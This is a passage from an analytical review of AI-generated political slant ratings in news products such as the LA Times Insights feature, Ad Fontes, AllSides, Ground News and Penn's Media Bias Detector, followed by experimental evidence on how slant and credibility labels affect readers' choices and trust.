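Newspapers, rating companies and news apps show slant ratings to readers or sell them to businesses, and several now use AI to produce them. Much less evidence exists about these products than about models in benchmarks, and most of it comes from the products' makers. The table covers five systems and shows whether each maker's description includes a figure for how well the slant ratings match human judgement.

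| System | What it rates | Where the slant rating comes from | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times Insights | Single opinion pieces | An AI system from the company Particle | None |
| Ad Fontes Media's AI scores | Single articles | A model trained on human panels' scores | None in the launch announcement |
| AllSides Bias Checker | Single articles | An AI tool built around AllSides' method | None |
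| Ground News | Whole outlets | An average of three other services' ratings | None, as it makes no ratings of its own |
| Media Bias Detector | Single articles, averaged by publisher | GPT-4o | Reviewers agreed with 73% of its explanations |

### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began adding an AI feature called Insights to some of its opinion pieces. In *A letter to readers* (2025), the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, presented it as a way to show readers a wider range of views alongside the article's own. The paper also introduced a "Voices" tag for anything written from a point of view, which can include columns, editorials, reviews and news commentary. Insights appears only on Voices pieces that take a position on an issue, not on news reports.

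Two start-ups supplied the technology for the Los Angeles Times' Insights feature, according to Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered ‘Bias Meter’*. Particle, founded by former Twitter engineers, provided the slant label, one of five from Left to Right. Perplexity, an AI company, provided the arguments against the piece. Readers see both when they click a button. *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Click2Houston, describes a column that Insights labelled "center-left" and paired with the argument that limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions protect American workers. The newspaper's editorial staff do not create the analysis, according to its page *L.A. Times Insights*.

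### The note about the Ku Klux Klan

A day after the launch, the paper removed Insights from a column by Gustavo Arellano about the history of the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes the sentence at issue. According to that sentence, some local histories presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

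Many news stories left out the last four words, as Arellano pointed out. The full sentence criticises the histories for playing down the Klan, but without those words it looks like the AI's own defence of the Klan. MediaPost's *'LA Times' Pulls 'Insights' Bias Analysis From An Article On The KKK* attributed the wording to the column. The LA Times's managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff that the note had not defended the Klan but was phrased so indirectly that people misread it, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Futurism describes a second AI-generated point, about a supposed lack of "formal proof" against the local Klan, and reports that Arellano did not consider the claims exactly wrong.

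The note was still a poor addition to the column. A feature that attaches a contrasting view to every argument will attach one to an argument against the Klan, and an editor would probably have cut the note. But the fault was in text generated by Perplexity's system, so it is not evidence that Particle's slant labels were wrong.

### Whether the labels were too close to the centre

The evidence against the labels comes from AllSides, which reviewed 33 articles the paper had labelled and rated more than a third of them further left than the paper did. AllSides took this as a sign that the AI is biased to the left, because a left-leaning rater tends to see left-leaning columns as moderate. It also said the labels made the paper look more balanced than it is.

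AllSides has an interest in the matter. It offers news organisations a rival tool, and it disclosed that it worked with the paper from November 2024 to February 2025, sharing its technology and advising on AI ratings of individual articles. The paper then launched a feature that does not use AllSides' technology.

Its comparison leaves out how many of the 33 articles it rated further right than the paper did. If that number was also about a third, the two raters just disagreed often. Some disagreement is normal, since human rating services often disagree with each other too.

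Even a one-sided difference would not establish a left-wing bias, because centre collapse, in which a model calls too many pieces centrist, would produce the same difference on these articles. Most of the paper's opinion pieces lean left, so a model with centre collapse would rate them to the right of a human panel's ratings. Testing the model on conservative columns as well would distinguish the two explanations. A left-leaning model would rate those columns too far right, and a model with centre collapse would rate them too close to the centre.

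### The newsroom's objections and the owner's defence

The newsroom's union, the LA Times Guild, objected mainly to the lack of human oversight. Its vice chair, Matt Hamilton, said AI analysis that editors had not vetted would do little to increase trust in the media. He also said the money could have gone to reporters, who had received no cost-of-living increase since 2021. Gizmodo reports that the union was not necessarily against showing readers opposing opinions.

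Other critics objected to the labels themselves, however accurate. Deseret News quotes Mariel Garza, the L.A. Times's former editorials editor, who called the idea of a bias meter "kind of an insult to intelligence" and thought writers would resent such simple categories. Benton (2025), in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that the labels make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds, because a conservative who finds a column convincing must now also accept agreeing with something marked "Left". The dispute at the L.A. Times produced no data on whether readers behave this way.

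In his defence, Soon-Shiong said that opinion pages with only one side become an echo chamber. He said he expected to "take a lot of heat" for broadening them, and he was also looking for more conservative and moderate columnists. His critics accused him of trying to please President Trump. He had blocked the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024, and all six members of its editorial board left after he began making changes.

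Press reports have confused Insights with a "bias meter", a visual gauge like the ones AllSides displays. Becerra told staff in April 2025 that he was relieved the paper had never launched the meter. Insights was still appearing on opinion pieces that month. The page describing it was still online in July 2026, so the paper does not seem to have formally ended the feature, though it may no longer use it.

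### How Ad Fontes extends its human ratings

Ad Fontes Media's analysts cannot read everything that news sites publish, so the company trained a model to imitate them. Otero explains in *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources* that the company trained the model on 70,000 pieces of content that its three-person panels had already scored.

Human panels still rate the most important stories of the day, and the AI rates the many other articles, according to a press release from Ad Fontes Media. The company also uses the new human ratings to improve the model. Otero says it combines the two because "AI alone isn't accurate enough" and people alone cannot cover enough articles.

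Her announcement gives no accuracy figure for the AI. The company could measure accuracy by keeping some human-rated articles out of the training data and comparing the model's scores for them with the panels'. Ideally, these articles would come from outlets that are not in the training data at all, because an AI that rates the long tail will probably have to rate many such outlets, and Baly and colleagues' classifier did far worse on outlets it was not trained on.

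The training data can also go out of date. Ad Fontes ties its scale to party leaders' current positions, so a model trained on both old and new scores would learn a mixture of standards.

### The AllSides Bias Checker

The AllSides Bias Checker rates the slant of a single article. AllSides says it designed the AI tool around its own rating method and that its politically balanced team continuously tests and calibrates the tool. The description includes no accuracy figure.

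AllSides' media clients can build the tool into their content management software, so that writers see a draft's slant rating and can revise the story before publication. The company compares it to Grammarly, which suggests corrections to writing. It names Newsweek, Spectrum News and Straight Arrow News as clients, and reports that all three earned Center or balanced ratings.

A rating becomes less informative when a writer keeps revising until the tool shows Center, because the result then shows only that the tool no longer detects slant. A model with centre collapse would also give a Center rating to drafts that many readers would consider slanted. AllSides rates publications that pay for its help in becoming more balanced, which puts it in an awkward position, though its blind surveys offer some protection.

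### How Ground News combines other services' ratings

Ground News, a Canadian news app, groups articles about the same event and uses AI to summarise them, but not to judge their slant. For that, it averages the outlet-level ratings of AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025) describes the app's coverage of a story about Florida ending school vaccine mandates. The app listed 69 articles, of which 55 per cent came from outlets in the centre, 37 per cent from the left and 5 per cent from the right. Because these percentages are based on ratings of the outlets, they don't measure the slant of the individual articles.

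Averaging also hides disagreement between the services. If the three ratings counted equally, The Economist would average about 9 per cent of the way to the left end of the scale. Readers who saw only a label based on that average would not learn that AllSides places the magazine outside the centre. Many of the app's outlets may not have three ratings to average, because the app collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets, several times as many as the Media Bias/Fact Check list in the GPT-4 audit.

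Ground News has different arrangements with the rating services. AllSides' chief operating officer told CJR that the app used the company's ratings without formal permission or payment. The founder of Media Bias/Fact Check said that it had no agreement with the app, and Otero said that Ground News pays Ad Fontes. Ground News declined to comment on its business relationships.

The app also rates outlets' factuality, but only paying users can see those ratings, so most readers see whether an outlet leans left or right but not whether it is accurate. CJR's main criticism is that how much a story differs from other coverage doesn't show how accurate it is.

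There is little evidence about what users gain. One regular reader told CJR that the app makes the partisan lines on an issue clear. Curtis Bram, a political scientist, surveyed more than 1,200 subscribers before and after they read four stories that one side of the press had mostly ignored. Three of the stories didn't change readers' opinions. The fourth, about limits on Cuban refugees, made Republicans more supportive of open refugee policies. The study tested the effect of reading neglected stories, so it is weak evidence for what the slant ratings beside them do.

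### Uses that readers do not see

Otero writes that brands, agencies and advertising-technology companies can use Ad Fontes' article ratings to decide where to advertise, so that they support reliable journalism and avoid "opinionated, misleading, and highly biased content". She also suggests that publishers could show the ratings to advertisers and that social media companies could display them in feeds. These are possible uses suggested by a seller of the ratings, and her list doesn't show how many customers have adopted them.

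Errors matter more when a business applies a cut-off to the scores than when a reader sees a doubtful label, because the reader can read the article and disagree. Suppose an advertiser avoids every article that a model scores more than 10 points from the centre, and the model's scores typically miss the panel's by about 3 points. An article that the panel would score 9 points from the centre would exceed the cut-off more than a third of the time. The publisher would lose the advertising and might never learn why.

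Otero's list also mixes slant with credibility, so an advertiser that avoids opinion will withdraw money from careful partisan publications as well as misleading ones. Customers could screen for Ad Fontes' reliability scores alone, but that would be fair only if those scores did not depend on slant. In Loru and colleagues' audit, the models' reliability ratings seemed to depend on it. Ad Fontes' model may not have this fault, but an advertiser would need to see a test for it.

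### How the Media Bias Detector rates an article

Of the five systems, the Media Bias Detector has the most published information about how it works. The University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab launched it in June 2024 as a free website. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes the site and its first users, and *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the data and the checks.

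The site began with ten publishers: the Associated Press, Breitbart, CNN, Fox News, The Guardian, HuffPost, The New York Times, USA Today, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. It added eleven more in May 2025. Five times a day, a program records each publisher's homepage and ranks the articles by position, headline size and any accompanying image. It deletes advertisements and mentions of the publisher that aren't part of the story, which should reduce the effect of source cues, then sends the 20 most prominent articles to the language models.

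OpenAI's GPT-4o then rates each article's lean, which the researchers define as how far it aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of Republicans or Democrats. The model writes a short analysis before giving a score from -5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). The website groups scores into five levels: Democrat, Neutral Leaning Democrat, Neutral, Neutral Leaning Republican and Republican. Users can see how each publisher's articles are spread across the levels and filter them by topic, date and article type. The site deliberately gives no overall verdict on which publisher is biased.

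This definition of lean covers more than favouring one side through wording or choice of facts. GPT-4o tends to associate climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argues. The site could therefore show a newspaper that publishes only neutral reports on climate change as leaning Democratic, and one that publishes only neutral reports on immigration as leaning Republican. It also charts each publisher's choice of topics separately, so a single editorial decision can appear twice.

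Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that differences between publishers are still informative, especially on the same event. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons within a topic, where the association affects every publisher alike, but it does not apply to a publisher's average across all topics. The Wall Street Journal, for example, was the most neutral of the ten publishers overall in 2024. But it leaned left on the environment and right on the Trump administration, so its average depends partly on how much it published about each.

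In the site's ratings, headlines also lean slightly more Republican than the articles below them. Haider and colleagues suggest that this may be a deliberate editorial choice. In political news, articles leaned slightly Democratic and headlines were close to neutral. This could also happen if GPT-4o defaults to the middle of the scale when it has only a few words to judge. That would not explain the business and economic news, where articles were close to neutral and headlines leaned Republican.

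### Checking the model's answers instead of labelling blind

At the launch, a data scientist on the project said that the correlation between the system and expert human raters "was really high", but the university's announcement (Scheffler, 2024) gives no number. The later paper by Haider and colleagues gives figures, but not a correlation.

Three doctoral students in communication each read the same 50 articles, two for each combination of five lean levels and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. After each article, the students read GPT-4o's analysis of its lean and rated how far they agreed with the analysis. They then saw GPT-4o's numerical score and could enter a different one.

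| Response to GPT-4o's analysis of lean | Share | Number out of 150 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 73.3% | 110 |
| Somewhat agree | 12.7% | 19 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 3.3% | 5 |
| Somewhat disagree | 6.0% | 9 |
| Disagree | 4.7% | 7 |

The researchers chose this method over blind labelling, in which the students would have scored the articles without seeing the model's answer. They reasoned that an article often has several defensible ratings, and that even people with similar backgrounds disagree about them. They also argue that the method resembles how visitors to the site look at a label and decide whether it makes sense.

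The weakness is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A student who would have scored an article +1 might accept +3 after reading a persuasive argument for it. The approval rate therefore measures how often people find GPT-4o's answer acceptable, which can be much higher than how often they would have reached the same answer themselves. A steady bias could also go undetected. If readers accept anything within two points of their own view, they would approve every score from a model that rated every article two points too far left. Haider and colleagues acknowledge the risk of anchoring and say that independent human ratings would have been more rigorous.

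The figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o's written explanations, whereas the site displays its scores. Unlike a normal day's news, the 50 articles included equal numbers at each lean level, and four-fifths had a lean score of at least two points in either direction. One student noticed that the model sometimes gave a political lean to stories that had nothing to do with politics. Such mistakes could be more common on the site than in this sample.

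Dutta and colleagues' study of television news is better evidence that GPT-4o can judge political lean, because the model's ratings closely matched those of human coders. That result may not carry over to newspaper articles. The Penn team also did not compare GPT-4o with any other company's model, so it is unclear how much the site's findings depend on the choice of model.

### What 13 experts said

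Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked or studied in journalism, communication or political science, including reporters, editors and doctoral students. They recruited participants through personal networks and chose people who had never used the Media Bias Detector. Each participant picked two of the ten publishers and spent ten minutes assessing their bias with any online tools they liked, then ten minutes using the detector. Two participants ran out of time, so the numerical results cover 11 people.

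On most questions, such as whether the method sharpened their awareness of bias, the participants rated the site about the same as the tools they had found themselves. They rated it clearly higher only for providing useful numbers to compare publishers, and they found it slightly more demanding to use. Because everyone used the site second, practice with the same two publishers could have raised its ratings, and fatigue could have lowered them.

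The interviews revealed more about trust. One participant immediately asked whether people were checking the AI's classifications. Another was comfortable with AI classifying formulaic stories such as financial reports but wanted more evidence that it could classify subjective ones. Several asked to see the articles behind each label. One participant repeatedly compared the site's ratings with what they already believed about the publishers, and grew more confident when the two matched. This is a natural way to test an unfamiliar tool, but it favors ratings that match publishers' reputations and would make a correct but surprising rating look like an error.

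Many of the experts thought the site would better suit others, such as students or ordinary readers. One communication researcher liked having numbers ready to justify a news analysis. That use requires more confidence in the labels than a casual comparison does, because a researcher who cites them passes on any errors.

### What 150 news consumers said

The researchers then surveyed a balanced group of 150 Democrats, Republicans and Independents through Prolific, a service that recruits participants for online studies. The participants watched a short video about the site, followed a guided exercise and explored the site for five minutes.

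The participants put more trust in the labels than the experts did. When asked how much they trusted the labels, 76 answered "mostly" and 52 "somewhat". Their average trust did not change noticeably when the researchers then told them that AI had produced the labels. They reported more trust after learning that people check samples of the AI's work, and said that seeing examples of rated articles would increase it further. One of the most frequent requests was for information about the political leanings of the team behind the site.

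Many participants also changed their answers to factual questions. Before using the site, they were almost evenly divided over whether The Wall Street Journal's economic coverage favoured Democrats, favoured Republicans or was neutral, and a quarter did not know the paper well enough to answer. Afterwards, 101 of the 150 called it neutral. Wang and colleagues describe this as the correct answer, but it is correct only in that GPT-4o had rated most of the coverage neutral. Participants would presumably have learned a wrong rating just as easily. Their general views about bias in the news did not change significantly, although 109 said using the site over time would definitely or possibly change them.

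The trust results are limited because the same people answered the trust question three times in a row, with no comparison group. Some may have repeated their first answer after hearing about the AI to seem consistent, and others may have guessed from the start that AI was involved. When a researcher adds that humans check the labels and asks the question again, participants can also guess which answer the researcher hopes for. A stronger design would give different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

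People recruited through Prolific are used to online tasks and may be more comfortable with AI than the general public. The 13 experts came from the researchers' own networks and may have judged the site more kindly than strangers would have. The experts discussed their trust in open interviews, while the survey participants rated theirs on a fixed scale, so the two groups' levels of trust can be compared only roughly.

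Most importantly, people who say they trust a label may not rely on it. The survey did not record whether ratings later led anyone to read different articles or believe a story less. It also did not include deliberately wrong labels to test whether participants would notice them. High trust is useful only if the labels are accurate, and self-reports cannot show whether they are.

The increase in trust after participants heard about human checks may have been partly misplaced. According to Haider and colleagues, people check the topic labels of about 150 articles a day, and found 86.5 per cent of the labels correct in June 2025. The lean labels, which are the most open to dispute, were checked in a single exercise with 50 articles.

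## Experiments that show readers a label on an outlet or story

Researchers test whether labels change what people read and believe by showing labels to a randomly chosen group of readers and comparing that group with readers who saw no labels. Most of the labels in these experiments came from human raters or from the researchers. Some describe slant and others describe credibility, and the two kinds have different effects.

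### How a label could change what readers think

Someone who has never heard of a news site may learn from a "Lean Right" label that it favours conservatives, and read its stories with that in mind. If labels inform readers in this way, readers' own estimates of a story's slant should move towards the label.

A label can also signal whether a story comes from a political ally or an opponent. In that case, a "Right" label should raise conservatives' trust in the story and lower liberals' trust. Alternatively, a label can make readers suspicious of accurate reporting, because "slanted" can suggest "untrue". An accurate story marked "Left" would then lose credibility with liberals as well as conservatives.

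Partisans tend to see neutral coverage as slanted against them, which psychologists call hostile media perception. A Democrat and a Republican can read the same balanced report and each conclude that it favoured the other party. A correct "Center" label will then look wrong to both, and they may decide that the labeller is biased too. Complaints from partisans are therefore weak evidence that a slant label is inaccurate.

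Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023), in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, found this pattern only among conservatives, who saw the news as slanted against them. They asked Americans to rate unlabeled political articles on a scale from 1 (very conservative) to 7 (very liberal). Liberals rated the articles 4.05 on average, almost exactly in the middle, while conservatives rated the same mix 4.91. About half of the articles leaned left and half leaned right, so this is only a loose test of how partisans see neutral news.

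### Slant and credibility labels on the same news feed

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *To label or not to label*, tested both kinds of label in one experiment. Gao's dissertation, *Mitigating Selective Exposure in Social Media Forums* (2021), gives a fuller account. The researchers built a two-column news feed, modelled on a Wall Street Journal project that showed liberal and conservative posts side by side. One column had seven liberal articles and the other seven conservative ones, all about Donald Trump or gun control. Six of the 14 articles were fake, either taken from fact-checkers' archives or made by altering real stories. The researchers removed the outlets' names from every article.

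The 122 people in the analysis (62 liberals and 60 conservatives) came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each saw one of four versions of the feed: no labels, slant labels (which the researchers call stance labels), credibility labels, or both. The credibility labels marked four real articles "Trustworthy" and four fake ones "Disputed". The other six articles had no credibility label, because platforms can rarely check everything. Participants chose at least five articles to read.

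| Share of articles read that matched the reader's politics | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Slant label, all readers | 51% | 65% |
| Credibility label, all readers | 61% | 53% |
| Credibility label, liberals | 61% | 47% |
| Credibility label, conservatives | 61% | 59% |

Slant labels made people read more from their own side. The effect was medium to large by the usual conventions for experiments, but people read only 5.5 articles on average, so it amounts to less than one extra article per person. Without slant labels, people split their reading almost evenly between the two sides. They may have wanted to read their own side all along but had trouble finding it, because nothing else on the page identified the side. Gao also suggests that the labels made people expect an unpleasant disagreement. People who saw slant labels scored slightly higher on a short anxiety questionnaire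 (1.18 against 1.08), but they filled it in after reading, so the result can't show that anxiety drove their choices.

Credibility labels had the opposite effect on reading. Opposing articles made up 17 per cent of people's choices when marked "Trustworthy" and 12 per cent when unmarked. Most of the overall change came from liberals. The difference between liberals and conservatives was borderline, and with about 60 people in each group it could be due to chance.

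The slant labels also seemed to make fake news more believable. People who saw them rated their agreement with the fake articles at 3.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.72 for people who didn't. They also rated the fake articles as less extreme, at 2.13 compared with 3.66. Slant labels didn't change either rating for real articles, and credibility labels didn't change either rating for fake ones.

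Such a large drop in perceived extremeness is hard to believe. People read fake and real articles at about the same rate, so a 1.5-point drop for the fake ones should have lowered the average for all articles by more than half a point. But the dissertation reports no effect of slant labels on perceived extremeness across all articles. The finding on agreement is more plausible, since readers may take any label as a sign that someone has checked the article.

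### NewsGuard's credibility labels in people's own browsers

NewsGuard, whose credibility ratings one of the audits used as a benchmark, also makes a browser extension that puts a coloured shield beside news links in search results and social media feeds. A green shield means the site scored at least 60 out of 100 on nine criteria, such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership, and a red shield means it scored less. The shields do not indicate political slant. At the time of the study, CNN and Fox News both had green shields, while the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit both had red ones.

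Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to install the extension in the early summer of 2020. After three to four weeks, they compared this group with the rest of their 3,337 survey participants. They also had records of the websites that 968 of the participants visited.

On average, the shields had no detectable effect on how much unreliable news people read, their trust in the media, or their belief in false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Every effect on browsing was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.08 would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

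Most participants had little to improve. Nearly two-thirds had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6 out of 100. They may also have seen few shields, since half spent no more than a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the paid group that installed the extension, 95 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another. If the lower figure is right, the effect on people who used it could be nearly twice the average effect, which would still be small.

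The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may be an exception. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4 per cent while the shields were on and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after the free version ended. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people gradually learned which sites to avoid. But the group had fewer than 100 people, and the researchers looked at it only after finding no effect overall, so the result needs to be tested again.

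Credibility labels work better in the laboratory, at least for unfamiliar news brands. A researcher writing for Poynter (2018) described two experiments, with 350 and 254 adults, in which participants generally found a story less credible when it was labeled not credible. They had never seen the brands before, whereas the people in the NewsGuard study already had opinions about most of the sites they visited.

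### What an outlet's name does on its own

Many readers already know which side a famous outlet is on, so its name can work like a slant label. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) measured how much the name matters in a preregistered experiment with 2,011 American supporters of the two main parties. Each person saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

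The researchers used a conjoint design, randomly varying the source, the author (a person, an AI or nobody named), the headline's slant, the topic and the number of likes all at once to separate the effect of each. The source was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or "AI News", an invented outlet that supposedly published only stories written by AI. The same headline could appear under different sources.

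| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the reader's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

An outlet with no advantage would win half of its comparisons. The gap in trust between friendly and opposing outlets is 24 points, but the outlets' names don't explain all of it. To keep the posts realistic, the researchers never gave Fox News a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC a pro-Republican one, so friendly outlets also had friendlier headlines. After the researchers adjusted for the headline and the other features, a friendly outlet had a 15-point advantage over "AI News" on trust and an 8-point advantage on reading. Opposing outlets did about as badly as "AI News" on both.

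The gap was about as large for veterans and infrastructure as for abortion and immigration, so the names mattered even on topics that divide the parties less. "AI News" is an AI-origin label, a notice that AI made the content. These readers distrusted news written by AI, but that result is not a basis for predicting how they would treat an AI's slant rating of a human reporter's story.

The headlines had a less even effect. People trusted neutral headlines about as much as those that favoured their own party, and trusted those that favoured the other party less. PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* describes a similar pattern for newsrooms, in which Democrats and Republicans both distrusted an outlet dominated by the other side but trusted one dominated by their own side no more than a balanced one. If slant labels work in the same way, a "Left" label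 will lower conservatives' trust in an outlet without raising liberals' trust much.

An outlet's name is only a rough stand-in for a slant label, because it also brings to mind presenters, past scandals and a reputation for accuracy. Participants also had to pick one of the two posts even if they distrusted both, so the percentages show which source they preferred, not how much they trusted it.

### Left, centre and right labels on single stories

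Bruchmann and colleagues tested slant labels in two experiments. In the first, 352 liberals and conservatives each read one article on a topic with little partisan interest, such as seaweed on Florida's beaches. NoBias, a company whose software labels articles by their wording, rated all the articles neutral. The researchers said each article came from a small Midwestern newspaper and labelled it left, right or centre, or gave it no label. Every label also said the source was "very credible", so the credibility rating was the same for every slant.

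The labels had no effect on how biased people thought the articles were, or in which direction. Liberals found articles with a "right" label somewhat less credible than unlabelled ones, perhaps because they took the label as a sign of an opponent, but the evidence for this effect is borderline. The labels made no difference to conservatives. The researchers say the experiment was too small to detect minor effects reliably.

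The second experiment used articles on guns, abortion and same-sex couples, half of which NoBias rated left-leaning and half right-leaning. The 533 participants saw an article with its NoBias label, with a "center" label that contradicted NoBias, or with no label. Again, the labels did not change how biased people thought the articles were. The "center" label raised the credibility rating of left-leaning articles to 5.19 out of 7, from 4.84 with no label and 4.86 with the "left" label. It had no such effect on right-leaning articles.

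NoBias, which sells bias labels, paid for this research. The results were unhelpful to the company, so its funding is less likely to have shaped them.

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found stronger effects with headlines. They showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each and asked them to rate the accuracy of each one from 0 to 10. One group saw the headlines alone. Others also saw the slant label from the news app Ground News, the same label reversed, or a ChatGPT verdict on the headline's accuracy.

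Ground News's labels raised the average accuracy rating, although a slant label contains no information about accuracy. Like the agreement with fake news in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this suggests that some readers treat a slant label as a kind of approval. The increase was large when the label matched the reader's side, and readers discounted labels that did not match. This supports the idea that readers use labels to tell friends from opponents more than the idea that labels make all readers suspicious. The labels affected liberals and moderates more than conservatives.

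Hoq and colleagues report these effects mostly as charts and significance tests, so their size in points is hard to judge. Several of the tests also treat about 21,000 ratings as independent, although they came from only 1,000 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. For comparison, the headlines' own slant had a modest effect. On an 11-point scale, people rated centrist headlines about 0.6 points more accurate than left-leaning ones and 0.4 points more accurate than right-leaning ones.

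### When a label contradicts the story or the reader

Reversing the labels helps separate the effect of the label from that of the text. When the labels were reversed, the advantage of headlines from the reader's own side shrank or became a disadvantage, so many people seem to have relied on the label even when it was wrong. Most of them probably could not tell from a single headline that the label was wrong.

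In the first experiment by Bruchmann and colleagues, participants who read full articles rated the "center" label on neutral articles 5.12 out of 7 for accuracy, and the false "left" and "right" labels 4.35 and 4.29. This could mean that reading the full article helps people notice false labels. But in the second experiment, participants who read left-leaning articles rated the supposedly false "center" label 5.22 and the "left" label only 4.56. Perhaps people find "center" easier to believe, whatever the article says.

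The readers may also have been right and the software wrong. The two articles about Louisiana's abortion law came from Breitbart, a strongly right-wing site, and Reuters, a news agency. The one classified as left-leaning was presumably the Reuters report, which many people would call neutral. The researchers relied on NoBias to classify the articles and did not first check its labels with human readers, so they cannot tell whether a reader ignored a correct label or rejected a wrong one. Researchers using an AI rater of unknown accuracy would have the same problem.

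There is one hint that labels can reduce hostile media perception. Conservatives rated the unlabelled articles 4.91 on the scale from conservative to liberal and those with NoBias's slant labels 4.45, which is closer to the middle. But the "center" label moved liberals' ratings away from the middle, from 4.05 to 4.54. The idea that labels inform readers doesn't predict that shift, and when researchers run this many comparisons, a few will look meaningful by chance.

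### Slant and reliability information on Facebook

The most realistic test of slant information is a five-week experiment on Facebook in early 2025, reported in *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025). The researchers recruited people through advertisements and, with their permission, recorded which news pages they followed. More than 3,000 people took part, according to the revised version (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026).

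Some participants saw a page listing news outlets they already followed, along with 12 from across the political spectrum that they did not. They could follow or unfollow each outlet with one click. One group saw only this page, a second also saw each outlet's slant, and a third also saw each outlet's reliability score from NewsGuard. The control group did not see the page.

In all three groups that used the page, the average slant of the outlets people followed moved towards the centre by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the initial gap between partisans and independents. The shift was about the same with and without slant information. People mostly added outlets from the other side rather than switching to centrist ones. Someone who follows both Fox News and MSNBC counts as balanced on this measure.

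In the group that saw reliability scores, the reliability of the outlets people followed rose by 0.22 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between participants with and without a college degree. It changed much less in the other two groups.

A likely reason is that people already knew the slant of their news but not its reliability, so a credibility label could tell them more than a slant label. At the start, people's estimates of the slant of the outlets they followed correlated at 0.61 with the measured slant. For reliability, the correlation was 0.19.

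Reliability scores had little effect without an easy way to act on them. Another group saw the scores but not the page with the buttons. They added an average of 0.09 outlets, compared with 2.07 in the group that had both, and the reliability of what they followed did not change. This matches the result of the NewsGuard study. Most apps and browser extensions show slant information without such buttons, but the researchers did not test that.

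Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing on a computer, following an outlet's page because of the experiment raised the chance of visiting its website in the next month by 11 percentage points.

### From the laboratory to everyday reading

Slant labels pushed readers towards their own side in the experiment by Gao and colleagues but had little effect in the one on Facebook. The difference may come from the outlets' names. Gao's team removed them, so the label was the only quick guide to an article's politics, whereas people on Facebook saw the names of mostly well-known outlets. Slant labels are therefore likely to matter most for sources that readers do not recognise, which are also the sources that AI models rate least reliably when given only a name.

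Laboratory participants also pay more attention to labels than ordinary readers do. Bruchmann and colleagues showed people sample labels and explained what they meant, then printed the label three times on each article. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two experiments in which readers barely noticed labels on news stories, and the labels did not change how credible the stories seemed. People remembered a label better when it explained what type of story they were reading. A small "Lean Left" tag could be just as easy to miss, though the labels in these two experiments did not concern slant.

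People's stated plans are also a weak guide to what they will do. When Bruchmann and colleagues asked participants how they would use slant labels in future, the average liberal was most likely to choose centrist articles (4.99 out of 7), then left-leaning ones (4.55) and then right-leaning ones (3.73). Conservatives rated centrist and right-leaning articles about equally (5.26 and 5.17) and left-leaning ones lower (4.08). Both groups ranked the other side's articles last, but on Facebook, where following an outlet affected their feeds, people chose to add outlets from the other side when a balanced list made it easy.

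Readers in these experiments also couldn't avoid the news entirely. Gao's participants had to read at least five political articles, and participants in the conjoint experiment had to choose one post from every pair. In everyday life, a reader who dislikes a label can skip the story or the news altogether. An experiment that forces a choice counts that reader as having picked the less unpleasant option.

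None of the experiments described here put left, centre and right labels into people's ordinary feeds for several weeks and recorded what they then read. One experiment did this with NewsGuard's labels, which rate credibility rather than slant. Nearly all participants across the experiments were American, so the results may not hold in other countries.

Labels on whole outlets also miss differences between stories from the same outlet, a limit these experiments did not test. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used a language model trained on expert ratings to rate about a million articles from some 100 leading American outlets. They found that 70 per cent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. A reader could therefore follow a balanced set of outlets but click mainly on stories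 that suit one side, and outlet labels would not show this.

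## Experiments in which the judgement comes from a machine

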